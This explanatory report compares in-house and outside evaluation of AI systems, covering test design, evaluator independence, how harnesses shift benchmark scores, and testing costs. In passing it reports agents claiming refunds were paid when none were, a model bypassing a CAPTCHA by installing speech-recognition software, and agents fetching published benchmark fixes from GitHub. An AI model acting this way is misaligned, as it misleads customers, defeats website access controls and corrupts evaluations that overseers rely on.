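# In-house AI evaluation or external evaluation providers: how companies should choose

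## What does evaluating an AI system involve, and who can do it?

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of how the system behaves. Someone gives the system an input, records what it does and scores the result against a stated standard. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can work out from its code how it will handle a particular job, so the company has to test it.

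Both developers and deploying companies need to evaluate AI systems. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models. Deploying companies build products or internal tools on models that somebody else trained, and there are far more of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

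Either kind of company can do its own testing, pay others to do some of it, or let an independent body test the system. The choice depends largely on what the testing is for. A product team wants to know what the system gets wrong, how badly, and whether yesterday's change helped. Customers, regulators and the public want grounds for trusting the system without taking the company's word for it. A private spreadsheet of marked answers can meet the product team's needs without giving the public any reason to trust the system.

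### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed, usually published set of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models or systems. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from popular Python software projects. The AI writes a fix, which passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. Benchmarks are only one kind of evaluation, and they often don't suit a particular product. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models, cites earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own purposes.

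A model by itself only produces an output from an input. To turn it into an agent that can look things up, fill in forms and carry on over many steps, a company adds software around it. This software, called the harness or scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools, manages its memory and sets the rules for when it stops. A configuration is one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings. Test results apply to the configuration tested, since the same model can score quite differently in another harness.

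A separate program, the test runner, feeds the tasks to the configuration, records everything that happens and adds up the scores. Anthropic's engineers call it an evaluation harness, a common but confusing name. The grader, which assigns the scores, may be code, a person or another language model, known as an LLM judge.

van der Maden and colleagues separate tests of a model from tests of a product. Model-level evaluation is about what the model can do in general, and benchmarks are its usual instrument. Product-level evaluation covers the complete system, with its interface and the way people work with it. A hospital that buys software to write up consultations gains little from knowing how the underlying model scored on an academic exam. It needs to know whether the notes keep the doctor's meaning, because one error could reverse a diagnosis.

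A team can evaluate an AI system before or after release. Before release, in offline evaluation, it tests the system on stored or invented cases with no customer involved. It can repeat the tests after every change, but the cases may not look much like what real users do. After release, in online evaluation, the team monitors live traffic, including error rates, complaints and a sample of conversations. It may also run an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and some get the new one. Live traffic is the best evidence of how the system performs, but the team finds bad answers only after customers have received them, and an A/B test takes days or weeks to produce a clear result.

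### Seven steps at an insurer

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent, built on a developer's model, to deal with its household customers. The agent would answer questions about cover, open claims, and pay small ones without human approval.

The insurer first decides what a good answer is. Van der Maden and colleagues split this into three decisions that people tend to treat as one: what to assess, how to measure it, and what level is good enough. The insurer might assess whether the agent describes the customer's cover correctly, measure that by the share of answers an experienced claims handler marks as right, and require 98 percent. It also has to settle matters of taste and policy, such as whether a correct but curt refusal is a good answer to someone whose kitchen has just burnt down. According to Anthropic's engineers, the video-editing software company Descript decided that its own agent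 must break nothing, do what the user asked, and do it well.

The team next collects test cases. The engineers advise starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and an insurer has plenty in its complaints files and call recordings. The set needs claims the agent should refuse as well as claims it should pay, or the team will end up tuning the agent to pay everything. Two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on each case. If two claims handlers disagree about whether the policy covers a slow leak behind a bath, either the case or the policy needs rewriting.

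Then somebody writes the graders. The same guide describes a set for a support agent handling a refund, and the insurer's would look similar. Code checks the database to confirm that the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through, because an agent can tell a customer that the money is on its way when no payment exists. Code also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100 dollars and sent a confirmation, and that the exchange took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge scores whether the agent showed sympathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the written policy. Code graders are cheap and consistent but reject good answers that take an unexpected form. Human graders are the most trustworthy of the three and the slowest. LLM judges can grade free-form conversation, provided that somebody has compared their scores with those of human experts.

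To run the tests, the insurer connects the agent to a copy of its claims system and has another language model play the customer. The test runner tries each case several times because the agent's behaviour varies, and resets the copy after every attempt so that a claim left open in one conversation can't affect the next. The agent must also be the same one that customers will use, including its harness.

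The insurer learns little from a score of 91 percent alone, so analysing the results mostly means reading the agent's outputs. In error analysis, people go through them one by one and sort the failures into types. Some failures turn out to be problems with the test. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was marked as failing a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-Bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer did. An insurer might not want an agent that finds loopholes in its policies, which is one reason for its own staff to do some of the reading. Other failures are real but hard to trace. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected plenty of results but still could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document search or the model.

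The insurer then decides whether to release the agent. It weighs the agent's remaining failures against the benefits, and should compare those failures with the mistakes its call centre already makes. It could also choose a partial release, in which the agent answers questions and staff handle payments. After any release, the insurer keeps monitoring live traffic and turns each new kind of failure into a test case.

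Last, the insurer may have to vouch for the result to people who did not see the tests, such as its regulator or a corporate client that wants to offer the service to employees. They need to know which version was tested, on what cases and by whom, and what was left out. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, so a new version of the model should be checked again.

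### What outside providers sell

A company can use different people or organizations for the seven steps, and can even divide a single step, such as grading, among them. Databricks' *Third-party scorers*, a page of product documentation, explains how users of MLflow's test runner can combine ready-made graders from outside libraries with graders they wrote themselves. The insurer could write its own cases, use a ready-made grader that detects attempts to talk the agent out of its rules, hire retired claims handlers to grade a sample, and bring in an outside body only to vouch for the result.

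| Type of provider | What it sells or supplies | Where the insurer could use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool makers | Test runners, ready-made graders, software for watching live traffic | Running tests, some grading | Braintrust, Langfuse |
| Suppliers of expert labour and test data | Professionals who write cases or mark answers | Collecting cases, grading | Surge AI, Mercor |
| Benchmark publishers | Fixed task sets and published scores, often free | Narrowing the choice of model | Sierra (τ2-Bench), the Terminal-Bench team |
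| Contract testers | Testing to the company's order | Anything from collecting cases to analysing results | Faculty, part of Accenture |
| Independent evaluators | Their own judgement of a system or of a company's safety claims | Vouching | METR, Apollo Research |
| Audit firms | Checks of procedures and records against a standard | Vouching | BSI, Schellman |
| Government institutes | Tests of advanced models, guidance on methods | Background on the underlying model | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

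Tools are the easiest item on this list to buy, but they do the least to determine how good an evaluation is. Anthropic's engineers suggest picking a framework quickly and putting the effort into the test cases and graders, since a framework is only as good as the tasks run through it.

Audit firms such as BSI and Schellman certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate is evidence that the insurer has a sound process for overseeing its AI systems. Newcomers often mistake certification for testing, but the auditor may never have put a question to the agent, so the certificate doesn't show whether the agent reads a policy correctly. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessments of the companies developing the most advanced ("frontier") models as concentrating on what the models can do and are inclined to do, with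 comparatively little attention to how the companies govern risk.

Some firms appear in more than one row. Sierra sells customer-service agents and also publishes a benchmark for them. Accenture advises companies on AI, installs it for them, and now tests it.

### First, second and third parties

Who runs a test matters most when a company vouches for the result. In a first-party evaluation, the company tests the system itself. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor working for the company tests it, and in a third-party evaluation, a body independent of the company does.

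If the insurer hires a testing firm, the insurer picks the firm, sets the questions, supplies the system, receives the report and decides whether anyone else sees it. Even if the firm's staff are skilled and honest, the regulator learns only what the insurer chose to ask and release, just as it would if the insurer had run the tests itself. A contractor that the company pays and directs is therefore not a third party.

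An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside frontier developers. Under its conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. These conditions allow a developer to pay the evaluator a flat fee, but not to give it a large contract for other work.

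Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models from the inside. The work includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Anthropic called this independent evaluation, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. Stanciuc also reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which makes Accenture hard to count as a third party under the forum's condition about other business.

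METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a stronger claim to independence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, which a company that controlled its evaluator could withhold. METR has already published one that was critical of Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

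People still draw the line in different places. In a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT classed the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers as second party, presumably because both work by arrangement with the developer. He reserved third party for open participation, where any user, journalist or hacker can report a flaw. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers set the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or merely agree to one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, disputes that the forum's standard for evaluators ensures real independence. The label on a report is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to find out who chose the questions, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

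### What developers and deploying companies each need

A developer is responsible for a model that huge numbers of people will use, often for purposes it did not foresee, so it tests both the model's general abilities and dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues argue in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, that developers cannot find every critical flaw, especially in settings they did not anticipate. Outside evaluators who want to check a developer's claims need access to unreleased models and training records, and they need to talk with staff.

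The insurer is asking a narrower question and has different information. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a model was made, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Developers have the upstream information and rarely share much of it with their customers. The insurer has, or could collect, downstream information, including its policies, complaints, and logs of what the agent did. Risk also depends on how the model is used. The same model might screen job applicants at one firm and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the screening would justify an independent evaluation.

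The insurer will also find fewer third parties to choose from. Independent evaluation has developed around frontier developers and catastrophic risks, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that it will become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poorly equipped to answer everyone else's. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, are an example of this frontier evaluation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the agreements.

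Developers also sell products, and their needs there are much like the insurer's. Anthropic's engineers say the Claude Code team began with feedback from colleagues and outside users, then added tests for narrow matters such as brevity and file editing, and later for subtler faults such as over-engineered code. When such tests reveal a weakness in the model, Anthropic can train the next model differently, while the insurer can rewrite the instructions, change the tools or switch suppliers.

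## How far do test results carry over to another model, harness or use case?

A published benchmark score comes from one configuration tested on one set of tasks. The insurer will have its own harness and tasks, and probably a newer model in a few months. The better published scores carry over to its setup, the more it can rely on them to choose the best model it can afford, and the less testing it has to do itself. Several research groups have measured how results shift when the harness, the tasks or the model changes. They worked mostly with programming and command-line tasks, which a computer can score, so their evidence applies more directly to coding agents than to claims handling.

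### Rankings that reversed

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen). They also ran GPT in Codex and Claude in Claude Code, the harnesses OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. They ran each of these 22 pairings on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations. The benchmarks consisted of 120 general terminal tasks from TUA-Bench, 99 professional workflows from ALE-CLI, and 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

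On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 36 of 63 tasks in the OpenHands harness and GPT solved 31. In PI, on the same tasks, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT also led in DeepSeek Harness (33 to 22) and openJiuwen (34 to 26). A company that chose Claude based only on the OpenHands scores and then built its product on PI would have had the weaker agent by a wide margin.

For four of the five models, the best harness changed with the benchmark. GLM and DeepSeek both did best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench, in OpenHands on ALE-CLI and in DeepSeek Harness on Terminal-Bench 4. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three, by 5.61 to 11.11 points. The developer's own harness was not always the best either. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 Claude solved five fewer tasks in it than in OpenHands. Codex was not the best harness for GPT on any of the three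 benchmarks.

### How a harness changes a score

To see where the differences came from, Li and colleagues read the logs of matched runs, in which one model attempted one task in two harnesses. In ten pairs of runs in OpenHands and PI, they found 192 points where something went wrong and the model could have reacted. The model began the response itself in 180 of them. Its most common response was to diagnose or patch the fault, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The models could usually repair an error once they knew about it, so the results depended heavily on whether the harness returned the error in a form they could use.

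In one task, Kimi made the same mistake in two harnesses but scored 0 in PI and 1 in openJiuwen. It had to move a text box in an image with the editing program GIMP, and both times it left out the line that closes GIMP, so the command hung. PI puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one, and Kimi had not. It received nothing more, and the run expired at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. openJiuwen stops a command after 300 seconds and returns a timeout message. With that message, Kimi worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed, all in 11 minutes. The pass was partly luck, because the image might not have been saved.

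Other harness rules also suit some models' habits better than others. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating an action that fails. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. GPT suits PI, which sets no time limits on commands, because GPT sets its own on more than half of them and so loses little.

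These mechanisms make large differences plausible, but they don't establish how large any particular difference is. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands was only five tasks.

### Reruns as the control

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same configuration does. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool. Their main comparison used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted a larger set, of which 445 tasks could be scored. They reran every model at least once.

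No harness was consistently ahead. On the hard tasks, each of the three was best for two models, and two tied on the seventh. On the larger set, Liu and Han compared every pair of harnesses on each of the four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and they could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points.

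On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13 percent of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching the harness also changed 13 percent, while switching the model changed 26 percent. The agents edited much the same files after a switch of harness as after a rerun.

This instability limits what a small test can detect. Two runs over 45 tasks disagree on about six of them, and only those six provide evidence of a difference between the harnesses. Liu and Han calculate that, at that rate of disagreement, a test of 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time. It cannot reach a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of any size. With 445 tasks, a company has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

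A single run can mislead even on a larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run over the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team doing only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

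Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could therefore easily be chance, but its 19-task deficit in PI probably isn't, unless outcomes on Terminal-Bench 4 are far less stable than on SWE-bench. The safest conclusion is that GPT is clearly better than Claude in PI and that the two may be about level in OpenHands. This is a weaker claim than saying the ranking reverses, but it is just as much of a problem for a buyer who has seen results from only one harness.

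Liu and Han also found some real harness effects in particular pairings of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. When an answer reached the length limit, OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off answers in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

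### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Researchers who have studied this directly have reached opposite results. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in a common harness called Terminus-2 and in its own developer's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

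Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. They found 7.8 times as much variance between harnesses as between models. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.

The ratios of 5.2 and 7.8 depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose to compare, so they should not be read as general laws. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5 nano, so they were bound to differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that sat close together on a leaderboard and designed three harnesses to differ. The weakest harness could not retry a failed step, shorten a long history or check its own work, and the strongest could do all three.

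An insurer choosing between two leading models is in much the same position as Zhang and colleagues, since its candidates will be close in performance. But it probably wouldn't consider a harness that cannot retry a failed step. If it is choosing among established products, Liu and Han's comparison is the better guide. If its own engineers are writing the harness from scratch, a good version could well score 10 points higher than a crude one.

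In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to office work, such as reconciling records and preparing files for handover. They tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, with another 26 involving images and other media. On the general tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. They ran each task once, and the best and worst of seven single runs would differ somewhat by chance alone, so the smaller gaps are probably overstated.

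Qwen's gap, by contrast, came almost entirely from two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot. Its scores in the other five were within 7 points of each other. In Goose, Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line.

Harnesses can also affect how steadily a model performs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code 36 long research and engineering tasks, with three runs in each harness. The three models ranked in the same order throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the harness moved a model's best result out of three runs by at most 0.035. Averages were more sensitive to the harness, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own developer's harness. The average is the relevant figure for the insurer because a customer gets one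 attempt, not the best of three.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates two rankings that readers might take from a single leaderboard: one of complete systems, each a model in a stated harness, and one of models alone, whatever the harness. Using results from nine agent benchmarks, it estimates how reliable each ranking is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences, not accidents of the test. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone.

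Adding tasks would not fix this. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because running more tasks in the same few harnesses does not reduce the harnesses' influence. These estimates are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also warn that a reliable ranking does not imply reliable scores, since a system may stay at the top while its percentage score varies considerably.

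### Why the studies disagree

The number of runs accounts for some of the disagreement. Many of the small gaps in the single-run studies would probably shrink with repeated runs, but large gaps can persist. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every task four times, and one of their benchmarks was the same set of 45 hard SWE-bench tasks that Liu and Han used. On those tasks, Kimi K2.7 averaged 48.89 percent in OpenCode and 10.56 percent in Codex, while MiniMax M3 averaged 62.78 percent in OpenCode and 30.56 percent in Codex.

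| Study | Models | Harnesses | Runs of each task | Effect of changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Right Fit* | 5 | 6 | 1 | Up to 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4 |
| *Harness-Bench* | 10 | 7 | 1 | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39 for the tenth |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 7 | 3 | 1 to 3 | Within 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons on the larger set |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points |
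| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 4 | 3 | About 9 points between best and worst harness |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 3 | 4 | 3 | Same order of models; Kimi's average up 5.5 points |
| *When Agents Fail* | 4 | 4 | 4 | Up to 38 points on the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks |

The choice of models and harnesses explains more. Liu and Han did not test Kimi K2.7, MiniMax M3 or Codex, so they could not have found those two gaps. The two studies got similar results for the one pairing that clearly appears in both. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode solved 11 of the 45 tasks (24 percent) in each of Liu and Han's two runs and averaged 22 percent in *When Agents Fail*.

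Together, the studies suggest that most pairings of a capable model and a mature harness perform about equally well, but that a minority perform badly. Averaging over many pairings therefore hides how much the harness matters to anyone who picks a bad pairing.

A harness's settings may also affect its results. Liu and Han found that OpenCode was the worst of three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, while Yao and colleagues found that it was the best of seven for the same model. The difference in tasks may fully explain this. But Yao and colleagues also set the answer-length limit to the model's maximum, and cut-off answers apparently caused Qwen's trouble in Liu and Han's study. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode went from 86 passes to 99 in 146 attempts, a gain just short of statistical significance. If the limit explains the different rankings, buyers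 need to know a harness's settings as well as its name to understand what was tested.

Scores also depend on how completely the harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Some of a harness's apparent weakness may therefore come from a hurried setup.

The disagreement between *Finding the Right Fit* and *What Does a Harness Buy?* also remains open. They share no benchmark and almost no pairing of model and harness, so neither can confirm or refute the other's figures. Researchers also can't yet predict which models and harnesses will work badly together. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 in Codex and 70 in OpenCode on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, even though every Codex run finished normally. The researchers suspected that Kimi was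 choosing actions and then not carrying them out. They found this in under 7 percent of the Codex runs, and those runs scored barely worse than the others, so most of the gap is still unexplained.

### From one use case to another

General ability carries over fairly well between tasks. Shi and colleagues found that a single common factor explained most of the variation in scores across their 54 benchmarks, so a model that was good at one kind of work was usually good at others. They also picked 12 benchmarks such that each of the other 42 ranked the systems much like one of the 12. This is the best argument for relying on public scores, at least to rule out weak models.

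Specialised work fits the pattern less well. Shi and colleagues could not readily use results on other benchmarks to predict results on FinanceAgent (financial analysis) or LabBench (biology research). Household insurance may be another such case, but none of the public benchmarks in these studies would show whether it is. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a single benchmark ranks models for varied agent work with a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises this to 0.75. Good results on many benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence for a buyer than one excellent score.

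The advantage of a particular harness carries over less well from one type of task to another. Kimi K3 scored higher in openJiuwen than in PI on ALE-CLI as a whole, but its score in openJiuwen was 24.83 points higher on life-science tasks and 2.32 points lower on computing and mathematics tasks. These groups contain only 19 and 18 tasks, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

A benchmark's scoring may also differ from a company's own standard for a good result. Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for each finished part of a job. About half of all attempts earned at least 80 percent of the credit, but only a quarter completed everything. The best harness could depend on whether a company cared more about partial credit or full completion. GPT-5.6 Luna had its highest average score in Claude Code and its highest share of fully completed tasks in OpenClaw. In one task, the agent had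 to review cases against a written policy. Of 70 configurations, 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied. That omission can be a small deduction in a benchmark, but an insurer that has to justify each refusal to its customers might count it as a failure.

Sometimes an agent scores higher by doing something a company would forbid. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of those runs ended there and scored 0. The third harness, openJiuwen, sent its standard message telling the model to continue with the task. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and scored 1.

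Some published scores are also based on faulty tasks. Shi and colleagues had people check the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One programming task required exact labels and log messages that were not in the instructions, so a correct solution would fail. The leading models also scored above 90 percent on 13 of the 54 benchmarks, so those benchmarks do little to distinguish them.

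Agents may also find a benchmark's answers online. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A buyer who sees a high score on a public benchmark usually cannot tell whether the tester did the same.

### What a company can infer from a public score

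A company deploying AI can use public scores to shortlist models. A model that trails another by 20 points on several unrelated benchmarks is unlikely to do better on the company's own work, so there is little reason to spend time on it. The company should give almost no weight to differences of 2 or 3 points between the leading models, particularly if the publisher ran the test once on a few dozen tasks.

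Before relying on a score, the company should find out which harness produced it, including the version and settings, how many runs there were, and whether the agent had internet access. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every published result come with a "harness card" that gives most of these details, including the tools, step limits and retry rules. If the publisher doesn't identify the harness, a reader can treat the score as evidence that the model can reach that level in some harness, but not that it will do so in another.

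Public results are most useful to a company that buys a finished agent and uses it unchanged for the kind of work the benchmark covers. A software firm choosing a coding agent for routine bug fixes comes close to this. It would be buying the complete system that the leaderboard ranked, and Hardy and colleagues found rankings of complete systems reliable. The firm should still try the agent on a few dozen of its own bugs, since its code and its standards for a good fix will differ from the benchmark's.

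The insurer cannot rely on published scores in this way. Its agent uses the insurer's own claims system, policies and custom-built tools, so nobody has published a score for that configuration. The insurer has to test the agent on its own cases before release, even if the underlying model has scored well elsewhere. The same is true of any company that builds or heavily modifies its harness, works in a specialised field, or defines success more strictly than the benchmark does.

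The insurer must test again when it changes the model. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, a new model changed twice as many outcomes as a rerun, and some outcomes got worse even when the total went up. The insurer cannot tell from a better average on a public benchmark whether the new model still refuses the claims that the old one correctly refused. The harness may also suit the new model less well if engineers tuned its instructions and tools to the old model's behavior.

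A change of harness also calls for a check, but the first one can be small. The worst clashes between model and harness in these studies left obvious traces in the logs: commands that hung, answers that stopped halfway, and repeated calls to tools that did not exist. An engineer who reads 30 or 40 runs will probably notice such problems, and a gap as large as Kimi K2.7's in Codex would also show up in the scores. Showing that one sound harness is 3 points better than another takes far more than 445 tasks, or many repeated runs, which isn't worth the effort for most companies. After a minor harness update, a short set of standard cases is usually enough. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness that found no significant gain in score with the model held fixed.

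Developers have the reverse problem, because their customers will put a model into harnesses the developer did not build. OpenAI's score for GPT in Codex, or Anthropic's for Claude in Claude Code, is good evidence about that product but weaker evidence about the model. Hardy and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about a model test it in several harnesses and report how much the results differ. This can also help a developer find recurring errors, such as Kimi's incomplete edit commands, and try to train them out of the next model.

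## How does the cost of testing grow, and when is an in-house team cheaper?

Because scores carry over only partly from one setup to another, a company has to test the combinations it might really use. Their number grows by multiplication:

trials = models × harnesses × use cases × tasks × runs

A trial is one attempt at one task by one configuration. Suppose the insurer now wants AI for eight use cases, from answering questions about cover to checking repair invoices. It is considering five models, each in three harnesses, and has 100 test tasks for each use case. Running every task three times on each configuration takes 5 × 3 × 8 × 100 × 3 = 36,000 trials, which would cost $36,000 at $1 a trial or $180,000 at $5. A sixth model would add 7,200 trials. A ninth use case would add 4,500, but somebody would also have to write 100 new tasks and decide what a good answer to each looks like.

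Retesting after changes adds more trials. Checking one chosen configuration for each use case takes 8 × 100 × 3 = 2,400 trials. If the insurer does that every month, it runs 28,800 trials a year, nearly as many as in the original comparison.

### Testing in stages

In the full comparison, 14 of every 15 trials go to configurations that the insurer won't use. It can avoid most of that expense by starting with a rough test. It would first run 20 tasks once for each of the 120 combinations of model, harness and use case, which takes 2,400 trials. It would then run the full test of 100 tasks, three times each, on the two best configurations for each use case, which takes another 4,800. The total is 7,200 trials, a fifth of the full comparison, and costs $7,200 at $1 per trial or $36,000 at $5. Adding one model to the full comparison would cost at least as much.

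The rough test can eliminate the best configuration. With 20 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 11 points (the next section explains why), so a configuration that really solves half of such tasks could easily score 40 or 60 percent. Suppose that, for one use case, the best configuration really solves 80 percent of tasks and the other 14 solve 70 percent. If their results were independent, the best one would reach the second stage only about four times in ten. The odds are somewhat better in practice because all the configurations face the same 20 tasks. But if the insurer eliminates the best one, it won't learn of the mistake from the second stage.

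Keeping four finalists per use case instead of two reduces this risk and brings the total to 12,000 trials, still a third of the full comparison. The insurer should also judge the finalists only on their second-stage results, because some got through by luck and the group's first-stage scores will therefore be too high on average.

### What a trial costs

The $1 and $5 prices are realistic for many agent tests, but not all. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a trial. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 costs for three leading models, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives July costs for the mix of tasks the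 firm uses to rank models. The Decoder, a news site, reported the cost of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on what appear to be long office tasks.

| Tasks | Cost per trial | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks | $1.84 on average | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Airline customer service | $0.01 to $3.61, median $0.44 | Ndzomga |
| Coding, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | $0.08 to $32.00, median $3.26 | Ndzomga |
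| Coding, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi, Sun and colleagues |
| Artificial Analysis's mixed set | $0.21 to $2.75 | Artificial Analysis |
| Long office tasks | $17.79 and $22.30 | The Decoder |

The airline tasks are the closest to the insurer's customer-service agent. At their median price, 36,000 trials would cost about $16,000, compared with $640,000 at $17.79 a trial. The price also depends on how much a model reasons. Artificial Analysis's page on *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $10.85 a task, while its comparison *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists $2.37 for the same model at its lowest effort setting.

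Some tests cost developers much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500, or $475 a paper. It also calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to check how consistent the agents are, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

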